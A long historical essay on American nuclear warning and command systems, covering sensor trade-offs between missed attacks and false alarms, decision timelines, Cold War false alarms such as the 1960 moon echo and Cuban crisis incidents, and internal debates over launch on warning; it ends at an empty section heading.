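# Nuclear Warning and Command Systems: Planned for Surprise Attack, Tested by False Alarms

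## Missed attacks and false alarms: the two errors of a warning system

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and equipment through which a country's leader learns of a nuclear attack, decides how to respond and sends orders to the forces that would carry them out. The United States and the Soviet Union built the first such systems during the Cold War, when each feared that the other might try to destroy its weapons and leadership in a single surprise attack. Each system starts with satellites and radars that detect missiles and bombers. This equipment can miss an attack, by failing to report it in time, or raise a false alarm, by warning of an attack when none is under way. Either error could end in catastrophe, and much of Cold War nuclear planning depended on which one governments feared more.

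### From the sensor to the launch order

The American system is the better documented of the two. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, some estimates say it now comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. It operates in five stages: sense, assess, decide, transmit the order, and launch.

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. Heat and radar echoes are different physical effects, so a natural event that sets off one kind of sensor is unlikely to set off the other. Requiring the two to agree is called dual phenomenology. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators who investigated the system for the Senate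 Armed Services Committee, called it "a fundamental and critical design feature". Satellites and radars both give tactical warning, which is a report that missiles or bombers are already on their way. Strategic warning is intelligence, before any launch, that an adversary is preparing to attack.

Assessment means judging whether the signals amount to an attack. NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, does this for North America. In 1980 it shared its data with two command posts for the Pentagon and with Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. According to Hart and Goldwater, duty officers at the four posts responded to a suspicious signal by holding a "missile display conference". If NORAD's commander thought a threat possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.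 Only a "missile attack conference" would bring in the president, and nobody had ever convened one.

The president alone makes the decision. According to a companion brief on launch authority from the Congressional Research Service, he would hear the options from the Secretary of Defense and the military leadership, choose one of the prepared war plans or (time permitting) ask for an alternative, and identify himself with codes from a card he carries. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. The order then goes out to missile crews, submarines and bombers. If an attack has destroyed the command centers on the ground, aircraft can relay the order instead, according to *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook on nuclear matters. Bombers can turn back after takeoff, but ballistic missiles cannot be recalled after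 launch.

### The time available

A land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) fired from near the coast takes far less. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a naval officer's thesis that modeled the American warning system, gave a typical SLBM flight time of 9 to 12 minutes and a range of 4 to 15, depending on the submarine's position and the missile's path.

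Warning and launch procedures take up much of a missile's flight time. In Marsh's timeline for an ICBM attack, the satellites and their ground stations take about two minutes to report where the missile came from and which way it is heading. Classifying it as a threat takes another half minute, waiting for a second sensor takes three to seven minutes, and NORAD's commander then needs perhaps thirty seconds to state high or low confidence. Marsh also sets aside three to six minutes for carrying out a launch. That leaves the president about 14 to 21 minutes to decide. An SLBM fired from 1,000 miles away, with a twelve-minute flight, would leave zero to three minutes, and one fired from 500 miles away would leave none.

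Even the ICBM figure seems too high, because it doesn't subtract the time needed to reach the president and explain his options. Some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that he would have less than ten minutes.

How much this matters depends on how a government plans to respond to an attack. Launch on warning means launching after the sensors report an attack and before the first warhead lands, so every stage must fit into the flight time. The alternative is ride-out, which means absorbing the attack and retaliating with whatever survives. For the United States, that would mostly be submarines at sea and any bombers already in the air. Ride-out also needs fast warning. Bombers survive only if their crews take off in time, and Hart and Goldwater pointed out that SLBMs could destroy many of the radars and command posts, so the country would soon depend on whatever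 aircraft had taken off.

### Why sensitivity trades one error for the other

A warning satellite measures infrared light, and a computer compares the reading with those from earlier launches. Other things in the air and on the ground give off similar light, and sunlight reflected at the wrong angle can produce a similar reading, so somebody has to set a detection threshold. A threshold high enough to exclude most reflections will also exclude the occasional real missile with a faint plume, and lowering it to catch that missile lets the reflections back in. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the system had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch without burying its operators in irrelevant data, and that striking this balance was "a continuing problem".

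Their figures show that the American designers accepted many doubtful signals at the bottom of the system and relied on people higher up to reject nearly all of them. From January 1979 to the end of June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine missile display conferences, set off by harmless detections or by changes to the sensors. They held another 147 to assess detections that might have threatened North America. Over roughly the same period, only four events led to a threat assessment conference. One of these, in November 1979, was caused by simulated data that had entered a NORAD computer by mistake.

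Marsh used a two-by-two table of attack or no attack against counterstrike or no counterstrike. Two of the outcomes are errors: failing to respond to a real attack and launching a counterstrike when there was none. She argued that nobody can lower the probability of one error without raising the probability of the other. This is true for a given set of sensors, where only the threshold can be adjusted, but not in general. A better sensor can reduce both errors, and a second, independent sensor can greatly reduce false alarms with only a modest increase in missed attacks.

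Requiring two sensors to agree reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. Suppose, as an invented example, that each sensor gives one false alarm a year, that each alarm lasts ten minutes, and that the causes are unrelated. Both sensors will then be in alarm at the same moment about once in 26,000 years. But if each sensor would miss 5 attacks in 100, a system that requires both to agree would miss almost 10 in 100. Waiting for the second sensor also uses up three to seven minutes, which is most of the time an SLBM attack allows. And false alarms will coincide more often if their causes are related, as they are when both streams of data pass through the same faulty computer on their way to the command post.

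Marsh's table describes decisions, though, rather than sensor errors, and a false alarm kills nobody unless someone acts on it. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2019) considers the same combinations for a president, who may fail to launch in a real attack because he is unsure, or launch against an attack that does not exist. The article calls both "disasters that ought to be preventable" and attributes them to time pressure and the belief that a president can only launch at once or do nothing.

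### What an alarm is worth

How much anyone should believe an alarm depends partly on the equipment and partly on how likely an attack was before the alarm. Statisticians call this earlier likelihood the prior, or base rate.

If a warning system catches every attack and gives one false alarm a year, and real attacks come once in a thousand years, then only about one alarm in a thousand will be real. An officer who assumes that an alarm is a malfunction will therefore almost always be right. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the true ones.

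Now move the same system into a week of severe crisis, in which the chance of an attack is 1 percent. The chance of a false alarm in that week is still one in 52, or about 1.9 percent. For rare events like these,

probability that the alarm is real ≈ chance of attack ÷ (chance of attack + chance of false alarm)

which here is 1 ÷ (1 + 1.9), or about one in three. The machine has not changed. The prior has. The alarm is still more likely to be false than true, but it would take a very steady president to sit through a one-in-three chance that warheads are on the way.

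The formula also shows the drawback of extra sensitivity. If engineers lower the threshold and false alarms rise to ten a year, an alarm in the crisis week is real only about one time in twenty. The operators are somewhat less likely to miss an attack, but each alarm is much weaker evidence that one is under way.

Real alarms carry more information than this. Marsh noted that a display of many missiles is easier to judge than a display of one, since a massive launch strongly suggests a real attack. The false-alarm rate is also likely to change in a crisis, when forces are on alert and sensors have more activity to detect. The prior is the least well-supported number. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on how to combine warning signals, notes that the evidence behind these probabilities may be so thin that the figures are fuzzy, and that a prudent decision has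 to allow for that as well.

Much of the argument over launching promptly depends on this calculation. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics point out that the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War, and that a president who had acted on one within the 30 minutes would have started a global nuclear war. Defenders reply that no president would read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. That reply assumes an attack is unlikely to begin with, so it is much less convincing during a crisis than in a quiet year. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a satellite alarm to be false in September 1983, during one of the tenser years of the Cold War.

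Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, concluded from NORAD's data that if the superpowers launched on warning, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50% chance of producing a false alarm bad enough to trigger an attack. Marsh had already criticized an earlier model by Crissey and Sennott for counting as a false alarm every conference that officers called to evaluate a possible threat. NORAD settled these conferences by routine procedures, she wrote, before any senior official had a decision to make. Such estimates depend heavily on what is counted, as the gap between 147 conferences and four suggests.

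### Four routes to nuclear war

A nuclear war could begin in several ways. A government might attack deliberately, either out of the blue or to escalate a conventional war that was going badly. It might launch because of a false alarm, in which its sensors or computers wrongly reported an attack. It might misread a real event, such as a military exercise, a test launch or a rise in the other side's alert level, as preparation for an attack, and strike first. This is misperception, which can happen even when the equipment works. Or somebody might fire a weapon without an order from the lawful authority, which is unauthorized use. The term inadvertent war covers both false alarm and misperception, because in each case a government goes to war wrongly believing that it is under attack or about to be.

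In practice the routes interact. A government that has misread an exercise comes to think an attack more likely, so it will more readily believe the next false alarm. Precautions against one route can also make another more likely. If a government fears that a surprise attack will kill its leaders before they can respond, it can authorize field commanders to fire on their own judgment. This makes a surprise attack less attractive, but it also gives control of the weapons to many more people who might use them wrongly.

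In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, his testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) called this bind the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the lawful authority orders their use, and nobody must ever be able to use them otherwise. The "always" half supports deterrence, because an adversary who thought a clever first strike could paralyze the American arsenal would have a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. The "never" half matters because even one detonation could set off an escalation that nobody could stop. Feaver told the senators that measures for one half can weaken the other, that the right balance shifts with technology and the international situation, and that there is "no single optimal solution".

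Marsh described the same conflict as one between negative control, which prevents anyone from firing without authority, and positive control, which ensures that missiles launch when ordered. Negative control matters more in peacetime, and positive control matters more once a war has begun. A warning system has to serve both, with only minutes to establish whether a war has begun. A report from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) applies this dilemma to nuclear states in general, and adds that some of them may change their command arrangements during a crisis.

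One claim about the Cold War is that planners gave priority to avoiding a missed attack, while the recorded dangers arose in other ways. Official descriptions of the system give some support to the first half of this claim. The Congressional Research Service writes that American doctrine required the ability to retaliate against a massive Soviet attack that came with little warning, and that short timelines and preplanned responses served this purpose. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Secretary of Defense, lists five basic functions of the system, including getting the earliest possible warning, sending out launch orders and continuing to operate through a nuclear attack. Preventing a mistaken launch is not among the five, unless the instruction to "assess" a warning covers it.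 The Department of Defense now names protection against accidental, inadvertent and unauthorized access as one of the system's purposes. However, a list of functions is weak evidence of what planners put first, and the same history also describes how carefully the government kept the first atomic bombs in civilian custody.

The second half of the claim is also weak, because a list of accidents cannot by itself prove that the planners were guarding against the wrong thing. False alarms leave logs, investigations and Senate reports, but no incident file would show an attack that fear of retaliation had prevented.

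## 1950–1962: Warning systems and bombers prepared for a surprise attack

American planners in the 1950s remembered the failure to anticipate Pearl Harbor. On December 7, 1941, a radar crew in Hawaii detected the first wave of Japanese aircraft, but the officer who took their call was expecting a flight of American bombers and told them not to worry. Codebreakers in Washington had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, later argued in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) that signs of an attack had been buried among far more reports that pointed elsewhere. If she was right, a government could have good intelligence and still be surprised, so it could not count on strategic warning.

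The United States built little warning equipment at first. Wainstein and colleagues found that the armed services almost unanimously put atomic striking forces ahead of defenses, and that supporters of a large warning system made slow progress. That changed with the Korean War and an official estimate that the Soviet Union could deliver a devastating attack by 1954. In October 1953, soon after the first Soviet thermonuclear test, the Eisenhower administration decided to build a new warning network.

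Two panels of outside experts then helped to make surprise attack the standard planning case. The first, led by MIT president James Killian, urged faster work on missiles and on radar in the far north in its February 1955 report, *Meeting the Threat of Surprise Attack*. The second, led by the lawyer H. Rowan Gaither, reported in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. It warned that Soviet missiles might soon catch SAC's bombers on the ground, and recommended quicker reactions, more scattered bases, a missile-warning system and a large program of fallout shelters.

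### Wohlstetter's argument

Albert Wohlstetter, Roberta's husband and a mathematician at RAND, had already studied the problem for bombers. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954), he and three colleagues compared basing plans by cost and by how many bombers would survive to reach their targets. The Air Force planned to operate many of its bombers from overseas bases in a war. These bases were close to Soviet targets, which saved fuel, but also close to Soviet bombers, so a first strike could destroy most of the aircraft there with little warning. The RAND group recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the overseas bases mainly for refueling. By 1960, according to Wainstein and colleagues, SAC had gone from depending entirely on overseas bases to being able to attack from the United States.

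In "The Delicate Balance of Terror," a 1959 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Wohlstetter made the general case against the common assumption that two countries with hydrogen bombs would automatically deter each other. He argued that the size of an arsenal before a war proved little, because the attacker would choose the moment and aim first at the other side's weapons. Only the weapons that survived could deter. The force also had to be affordable and safe to run for years in peacetime. After surviving an attack, it had to receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the air defenses and destroy its targets despite any civil defense.

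A bomber that fails at one hurdle cannot attempt the next. In a hypothetical force of 500 bombers, if a fifth survive the first strike, three-quarters of the survivors receive the order, and three-quarters of those get through, about 56 reach their targets. Adding 100 bombers at the same exposed bases would raise that figure by only 11, while protecting the original force well enough for two-fifths to survive would double it. Wohlstetter also argued that Soviet leaders would not have to be reckless to attack, because in a bad enough crisis they might judge striking first less dangerous than waiting.

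A government whose forces can survive an attack can wait for proof before retaliating, so it does not have to act on radar warnings alone. Unlike bombers parked on runways, submarines and buried missiles therefore protect against an attack that radar misses and reduce the pressure to act on a false alarm.

Washington planned for the worst case despite weak evidence of the threat. American intelligence had once expected the Soviet Union to be able to launch 100 ICBMs by 1960. *U. S. Policy on Continental Defense* (July 1960), a top-secret discussion paper by the National Security Council's Planning Board, still forecast an "extremely dangerous threat" to bomber bases by 1961. That September, a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at only 10 to 25 launchers. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes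 an attack out of the blue as a remote possibility throughout the period, because war was more likely to grow out of a crisis.

### From two hours of warning to fifteen minutes

The Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line was a chain of radar stations across Alaska, northern Canada and later Greenland. Its designers assumed that Soviet bombers would fly over the Arctic, and they wanted at least two hours' notice. That would give the United States time to send up fighters, get SAC's bombers off the ground and gather its leaders to make a decision. The main line, with 57 stations about 50 miles apart, was built between the spring of 1955 and early 1957.

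A test from May to September 1958 measured both missed detections and false alarms. According to Wainstein and colleagues, SAC aircraft crossed the line 73 times at heights from 2,000 to 45,000 feet, and the main search radars detected every flight. But their automatic alarms went off about 9,750 times, and only 14 percent of these alarms were genuine, leaving roughly 8,400 false ones. The suspected causes were cloud, ice and electronic interference. A second type of radar, covering low altitudes, sometimes gave four false alarms a minute, and its operators stopped trusting it.

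Missiles made two hours' notice impossible. The Air Force had proposed a radar system against ICBMs in June 1955 but dropped it when the estimated cost reached $1.3 billion. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Force history, the Air Force revived the idea within weeks of Sputnik. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) had three sites: Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. Each search antenna at Thule and Clear was 165 feet high and 400 feet wide and sent out two fan-shaped beams, one above the other. A rising missile would cross the lower beam and then the upper one, and a computer could use the two sightings to calculate its path and roughly where it would land. This would give at least 15 minutes' warning.

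The written requirement of November 1957 specified that the system must reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric effects, so the Air Force knew of the danger before construction began at Thule. It planned to pair the search antennas with a second radar that could follow a single object, partly to reduce false alarms. After the Defense Department capped the budget, the Air Force postponed these tracking radars at Thule and Clear. Thule began operating in the autumn of 1960 without one, and tests of its first tracker lasted until December 1961. With money short, the Air Force put early detection first, though the trackers would also have improved predictions of where missiles would land.

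BMEWS also had gaps. In December 1960 the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, a Pentagon analysis office, finished a study, and its summary reached the White House with a *Memorandum from Col. Chapla to Bundy, March 31* (1961). The group expected 10 to 30 minutes' warning of an ICBM attack, but only if the Soviet Union launched more than about 2 to 15 missiles on the expected northern path. It expected no warning of an attack by submarine. A few missiles, perhaps too few for BMEWS to register, could destroy the sites from which U.S. leaders would give orders.

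### Bombers on alert

Fifteen minutes was too short for a considered decision about nuclear war, but bombers could take off in that time. In the early 1960s, SAC kept half its B-52s on ground alert, with crews ready to take off within 15 minutes. Wainstein and colleagues report that the whole alert force could be in the air in as little as 11 minutes, with up to 200 aircraft leaving in the busiest minute. Far fewer would escape if warning was shorter. Only 14 percent of the alert aircraft could take off within eight minutes at SAC's normal readiness, and 43 percent at the highest level short of war.

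Airborne alert was meant for an attack that came without warning. Some armed bombers stayed in the air at all times, so that an attack on their bases could not destroy them. The Planning Board noted the cost and the strain on maintenance and crews. Keeping armed bombers in the air was also dangerous. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a short survey, records numerous accidents involving nuclear-armed aircraft in these years, including crashes and bombs dropped by mistake, and several of these accidents nearly caused a nuclear explosion.

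The Bomb Alarm System was meant for an attack in which missiles had already begun to land. It used optical sensors to detect and locate nuclear explosions. The Planning Board hoped that Soviet missiles would land at different times, so that news of the first explosions would give bombers at other bases time to leave. Until BMEWS was working, that news would be the only sign of a missile attack.

The same sensors might also help commanders retaliate without orders from Washington. The National Security Council's planners discussed a rule that would let subordinate commanders launch the surviving missiles once more than a set number of bases had been hit. They advised against relying only on this rule, because nobody could foresee every way a nuclear war might begin.

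### Safeguards against starting a war by mistake

The bombers had a safeguard that missiles lacked. Under what SAC called positive control (a narrower use of the term than Marsh's), they could take off on an ambiguous warning and fly toward their targets, but had to turn back unless they received a further order to go ahead. Historians usually credit Wohlstetter's group at RAND with the idea, which also became known as "fail-safe". Because the bombers would also turn back if the radio failed, the designers accepted some risk that a real retaliation would fail in order to avoid an attack that nobody had ordered.

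Positive control let SAC treat a false alarm as an expensive exercise, but it did less to keep Moscow from mistaking the bombers for a real attack. In April 1958, after an American press report that SAC had launched bombers in response to mistaken radar signals, the Soviet government complained to the UN Security Council. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko pointed out that if both sides behaved this way, each would see the other's bombers coming and conclude that the attack was real.

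The Planning Board recognized that missiles would remove the safeguard of recall. It called it "essential" to avoid launching forces beyond recall on the mistaken belief that an attack was under way. It also doubted that BMEWS or any other warning system could justify launching missiles "before bombs have detonated". This was a second reason to want a reliable Bomb Alarm System, which would report actual explosions. According to Wainstein and colleagues, planners apparently regarded the 15-minute bomber alert as a stopgap until missiles that could ride out an attack replaced much of the force, which was Wohlstetter's long-term answer. The Board's paper was written for discussion and was not settled policy, but it is hard to reconcile with a claim that planners overlooked false alarms.

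Preventing unauthorized use required different measures. The two-person rule prohibited anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or launching one alone. Fred Iklé, also at RAND, proposed coded locks in a 1958 study of accidental and unauthorized detonations. Such a lock, later called a permissive action link, keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The idea gained support after members of Congress visited NATO bases in 1960 and found allied aircraft carrying American bombs, guarded by a single American sentry. President Kennedy ordered locks for the American weapons assigned to NATO in June 1962, and the work had barely begun when the Cuban missile crisis broke out in October.

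SAC was less willing to have locks on its own weapons, because a missing code could prevent a launch that the president had ordered. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that SAC had kept the codes on its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros for years. The Air Force has denied this.

### The moon and the broken telephone line

On October 5, 1960, within a week of starting operation, the radar at Thule reported objects rising over the horizon, and the display at NORAD went to alarm level five, the highest. The radar had detected the moon, which nobody had programmed the computer to exclude. The alarm did not last because, as Ray reports, the computer predicted no points of impact and the moon took about 20 minutes to move from the lower beam to the upper one, far longer than a missile would take. Wainstein and colleagues agree that both NORAD and SAC treated the alarm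 as false. Engineers then changed the system so that echoes from the moon no longer reached the computer.

Popular versions are more frightening. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) says the radar reported a massive attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 5 Oktober 1960*, a Danish peace chronology, repeats a story in which aircraft took off, crews fueled missiles and 20 minutes passed before anyone understood the mistake. Neither official history mentions any of this. The Danish account also calls the radar "White Alice", which was a communications network in Alaska, and its 20 minutes may be a garbled version of the gap between the two beams. Although official historians have reasons to play down an embarrassment, their two accounts agree here and the technical details fit.

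More false alarms followed at BMEWS. Some came from test equipment that leaked radio signals and from vehicles driving near the antennas. Others came from orbiting satellites and their fragments, which were harder to dismiss because they crossed both beams as a missile would. Engineers responded by fitting suppressors to the vehicles, moving the test equipment into shielded rooms and, in July 1961, modifying the system to screen out satellites.

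The next serious false alarm came on November 24, 1961, when, according to the usual account, SAC headquarters in Nebraska lost contact with Thule and NORAD at the same time. The equipment might have failed, but the lines were supposed to be independent, so losing them together could also mean an attack. SAC ordered its alert crews to start their engines and wait. A B-52 flying near Thule then reached the station by radio and learned that it was undamaged. All the lines ran through one telephone relay station in Colorado, where an overheated motor had caused the outage.

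Ray does not list the episode among the system's early faults, so it has weaker support than the moon echo, but the network's layout makes it plausible. Thule had two routes to NORAD in Colorado, one by undersea cable and one by radio. The Air Force had rejected a plan to send Thule's missile data straight to SAC in Nebraska, so the data went through Colorado, where a single fault could cut both routes. Fylingdales did not start operating until September 1963, so some retellings are wrong to add that SAC lost contact with it too.

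### The Cuban crisis

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and both countries put their forces on alert. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of how organizations handle hazardous technology, the political scientist Scott Sagan used declassified records to reconstruct several errors from those weeks. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list of nuclear mishaps follows Sagan's account where sources disagree on details.

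The alert created new hazards. *The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, an official history that McMullen, Volan and colleagues wrote soon afterward, describes how fighters with nuclear weapons moved to airfields that lacked security fences and lighting. There were too few trained guards, so maintenance men stood watch. People at one West Coast base heard fighters taking off and, as one person there put it, "weren't quite sure if they had a BMEWS warning". SAC sent four bombers to an air defense base in California whose staff did not know they were coming.

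Safety rules also conflicted. Air Force regulations allowed a pilot in trouble to jettison a nuclear weapon if landing with it was riskier. But the American command within NORAD ordered crews to disable the release mechanism when moving weapons between bases, and its order prevailed. At the first Minuteman missile base, in Montana, a launch was supposed to require the agreement of two control centers, but Sagan found that crews worked around this requirement because only one center was ready.

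Late on October 25, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which also sounded at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired and signaled pilots to take off in nuclear-armed fighters. The pilots knew that commanders had canceled practice alerts, so they believed a war had begun. A call to Duluth revealed the mistake, and an officer drove onto the runway to stop the aircraft. McMullen and colleagues confirm that part of an F-106 squadron had moved to Volk Field. They also describe a new procedure from early November for passing sabotage reports up through the command posts, though it is unclear whether the Duluth alarm prompted it.

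Soviet officers might have mistaken two other events for an attack. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells Sagan's account of an Atlas missile that was awaiting a test launch in California when the alert began. The Air Force launched it on schedule on October 26, while nearby missiles on the same base were being fitted with nuclear warheads. The next day an American U-2 spy plane on a flight to the Arctic strayed over Siberia. Soviet fighters went after it, and American fighters carrying nuclear missiles took off from Alaska to protect it. Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a bomber. The two governments had no direct line to explain either event, and did not set one up until 1963. Glaeser, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, argues that rapidly deploying forces had weakened both leaders'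 control over them, while each still believed the other controlled his own.

The clearest false alarm of a missile attack came on October 28. The United States had hurriedly turned several radars toward Cuba, from which a missile could reach Florida within minutes. Shortly before 9 a.m., radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, told NORAD that a missile from Cuba would land near Tampa at 9:02. According to Sagan, a test tape simulating such a launch was running when a real satellite came over the horizon, and the operators confused the two. The office that normally told them when to expect satellites had been given other work during the crisis.

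Other radars that should have checked Moorestown's report were not working. McMullen and colleagues support this for the radar at Thomasville, Alabama, where technicians did not finish the conversion until October 29 and a missile-warning team took over early the next day. NORAD had almost no time to act on the report before the predicted impact. At 9:02 the Bomb Alarm System showed no explosion at Tampa, and the operators soon found their mistake.

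## 1962–1979: How launch on warning entered American war plans

During the Cuban crisis, SAC also began putting its first Minuteman missiles into silos in Montana. Crews could need 15 minutes to launch the older, liquid-fueled ICBMs, but Minuteman burned solid fuel and could launch almost at once. On October 26, 1962, Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert told President Kennedy that once the first twenty missiles were on normal alert, crews would be able to launch them within thirty seconds. BMEWS gave about 15 minutes' warning, so the United States was acquiring a rudimentary ability to launch on warning, as Burr (2001) points out in *Launch on Warning*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary.

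Officials had discussed the idea before Minuteman existed. In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, an MIT professor and science adviser, told President Eisenhower that infrared sensors could give enough warning to fire American missiles before an attack destroyed them. In November 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, assured a senator that 15 minutes would be enough to assess the warning, hold an emergency conference with the president, send the order, and launch every alert bomber and some of the Atlas missiles. Burr doubts this would have worked, because crews could not launch an Atlas quickly unless they had already fueled it.

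McNamara did not want to launch on warning, according to a witness to one of his meetings. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's weapons development, was arguing for MIDAS, a planned satellite with infrared sensors, saying it would make launch on warning possible. McNamara, furious, told him that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles. In August 1962 he refused to deploy MIDAS, citing its cost, its overlap with other warning systems, and the hardening of missile silos, which made early warning less important. The outburst is known only from the witness's later recollection, but it is consistent with the MIDAS decision and with McNamara's opposition to launch on warning long after he left the Pentagon.

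His department nevertheless built a missile force suited to quick launch. Minuteman's main targets were about 600 Soviet bomber bases, missile sites and other installations that the Air Force wanted to destroy before Soviet forces could use them. The National Security Archive (2019) treats launch on warning as a logical result of planning to hit such "time urgent" targets. If so, the demand for speed came from plans to attack Soviet weapons as well as from fear of a surprise attack.

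By 1968 SAC's planners were worried about a "pindown" attack. Soviet submarines would explode warheads high above the Minuteman bases, and the radiation would destroy any missile launched. The remaining missiles would still be in their silos when the more powerful Soviet ICBMs arrived. The planners called "fire on warning" the best military answer but judged it "politically unacceptable". The Archive suggests this was probably because it would reduce the president's control. The planners hoped that better warning systems and faster procedures would weaken the objections.

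### Vulnerable silos and the case for launching early

McNamara had counted on hardened silos to make a quick launch unnecessary, but by the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union was deploying the SS-9, a large ICBM that might one day carry several independently aimed warheads. Arming 306 SS-9s with three warheads each instead of one would raise the maximum number of Minuteman silos they could attack from 306 to 918, out of 1,000.

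In *Arms Control Implications of Strategic Offensive Weapon Systems* (1971), a study for the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, analysts at the missile manufacturer McDonnell Douglas saw no appreciable threat to American silos yet. But they estimated that if the Soviet Union worked hard on multiple warheads and accuracy, it could destroy 85 percent of the silos by 1976 if the United States did not launch its missiles before the warheads hit. The Defense Department expected the danger by the mid-1970s, while the intelligence agencies expected it later in the decade at the earliest.

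Meanwhile the Air Force had revived the infrared satellite under a new name, the Defense Support Program. From the early 1970s, its satellites could report a launch within about two minutes, which gave nearly 30 minutes' warning of an ICBM attack instead of BMEWS's 15. If the United States launched its Minuteman missiles within that time, Soviet missiles would hit empty silos no matter how accurate they were.

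Supporters saw deterrence as the main benefit. Frank Perez, a State Department intelligence analyst, argued that Soviet leaders would be less likely to strike first if they knew that Minuteman missiles could be launched before Soviet warheads hit them. The capability would also give the president an alternative to riding out the attack, such as firing 200 to 300 missiles at military targets away from cities. Perez added that he was not advocating the policy. Harold Brown, a physicist and then a delegate to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), thought the capability would make an attack on the silos "relatively risky and unattractive" to Moscow. He also did not go as far as recommending it as a doctrine, and conceded that it was not a "sure tactic".

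This argument holds as long as Soviet planners cannot rule out a prompt launch. *The U.S. ICBM Force*, a RAND study by Builder and colleagues (1975), therefore recommended developing the capability without announcing a policy of using it. They expected fierce opposition to any announcement, and did not think the ICBMs' survival was important enough to justify such an "awesome" commitment.

Senior officials took a similar position at a National Security Council meeting in December 1975. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said that Minuteman missiles launched on warning could by themselves cause 80 million Soviet casualties, and he and the Pentagon's leaders wanted Moscow to remain unsure whether the United States would launch on warning. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, saw no disadvantage in appearing irrational to the Soviets on this point. The Air Force proposed to make the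 threat more believable by launching a Minuteman from California in response to a satellite warning, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense canceled the demonstration.

Although the capability was meant only to create uncertainty, it still had to work, so crews had to train for it. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, recalled practicing launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974. This is one man's memory, but Pentagon analysts also appear to have treated the capability as operational by 1978. The United States had therefore accepted some of the risk of launch on warning long before the option had a place in the war plan.

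### Objections inside the government

In 1960, NATO's commander wanted missiles that could respond within two to five minutes of a warning. Gerard Smith, then the State Department's director of policy planning, questioned the need for "instant reaction." By 1970 he was leading the American delegation at SALT. When his Soviet counterpart remarked that governments could now launch missiles from their silos before an attack landed, Smith asked whether anyone should do so on "the possibly fallible reading of signals" from warning equipment. He admitted that Soviet uncertainty about American intentions might have some deterrent value. But he thought it more dangerous for Moscow to misunderstand American policy, so he quoted the Secretary of Defense's hope that no administration would ever adopt launch on warning.

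Paul Nitze, a hard-liner on the same delegation, shared the fear of a Soviet first strike but disliked this remedy. He told a colleague in October 1970 that if the silos became vulnerable, the United States could build a first-strike force of its own, launch on warning, or move its missiles to sea. He called launch on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis, though he thought Washington might "be forced" into it. Moving to sea was closest to Albert Wohlstetter's principle, since submarines could wait for proof of an attack. But officials who wanted to keep the ICBMs worried about how American leaders would behave in a crisis if a large part of the force seemed vulnerable.

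K. Wayne Smith, an analyst on the National Security Council staff, doubted even launch on warning's value as a deterrent. He argued that in a crisis it could encourage either side to act too soon. The uncertainty that discourages a surprise attack in calm times could persuade a frightened government that it has no time to wait.

Fred Iklé, who had worked on coded locks at RAND, directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency by 1975. At the December meeting, he called launch on warning dangerous and "accident prone". Kissinger replied that command arrangements could prevent any launch without the president's authority. This addressed unauthorized use, but Iklé also worried that the president might authorize a launch because of a false warning.

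### False-alarm rates and the two-sensor argument

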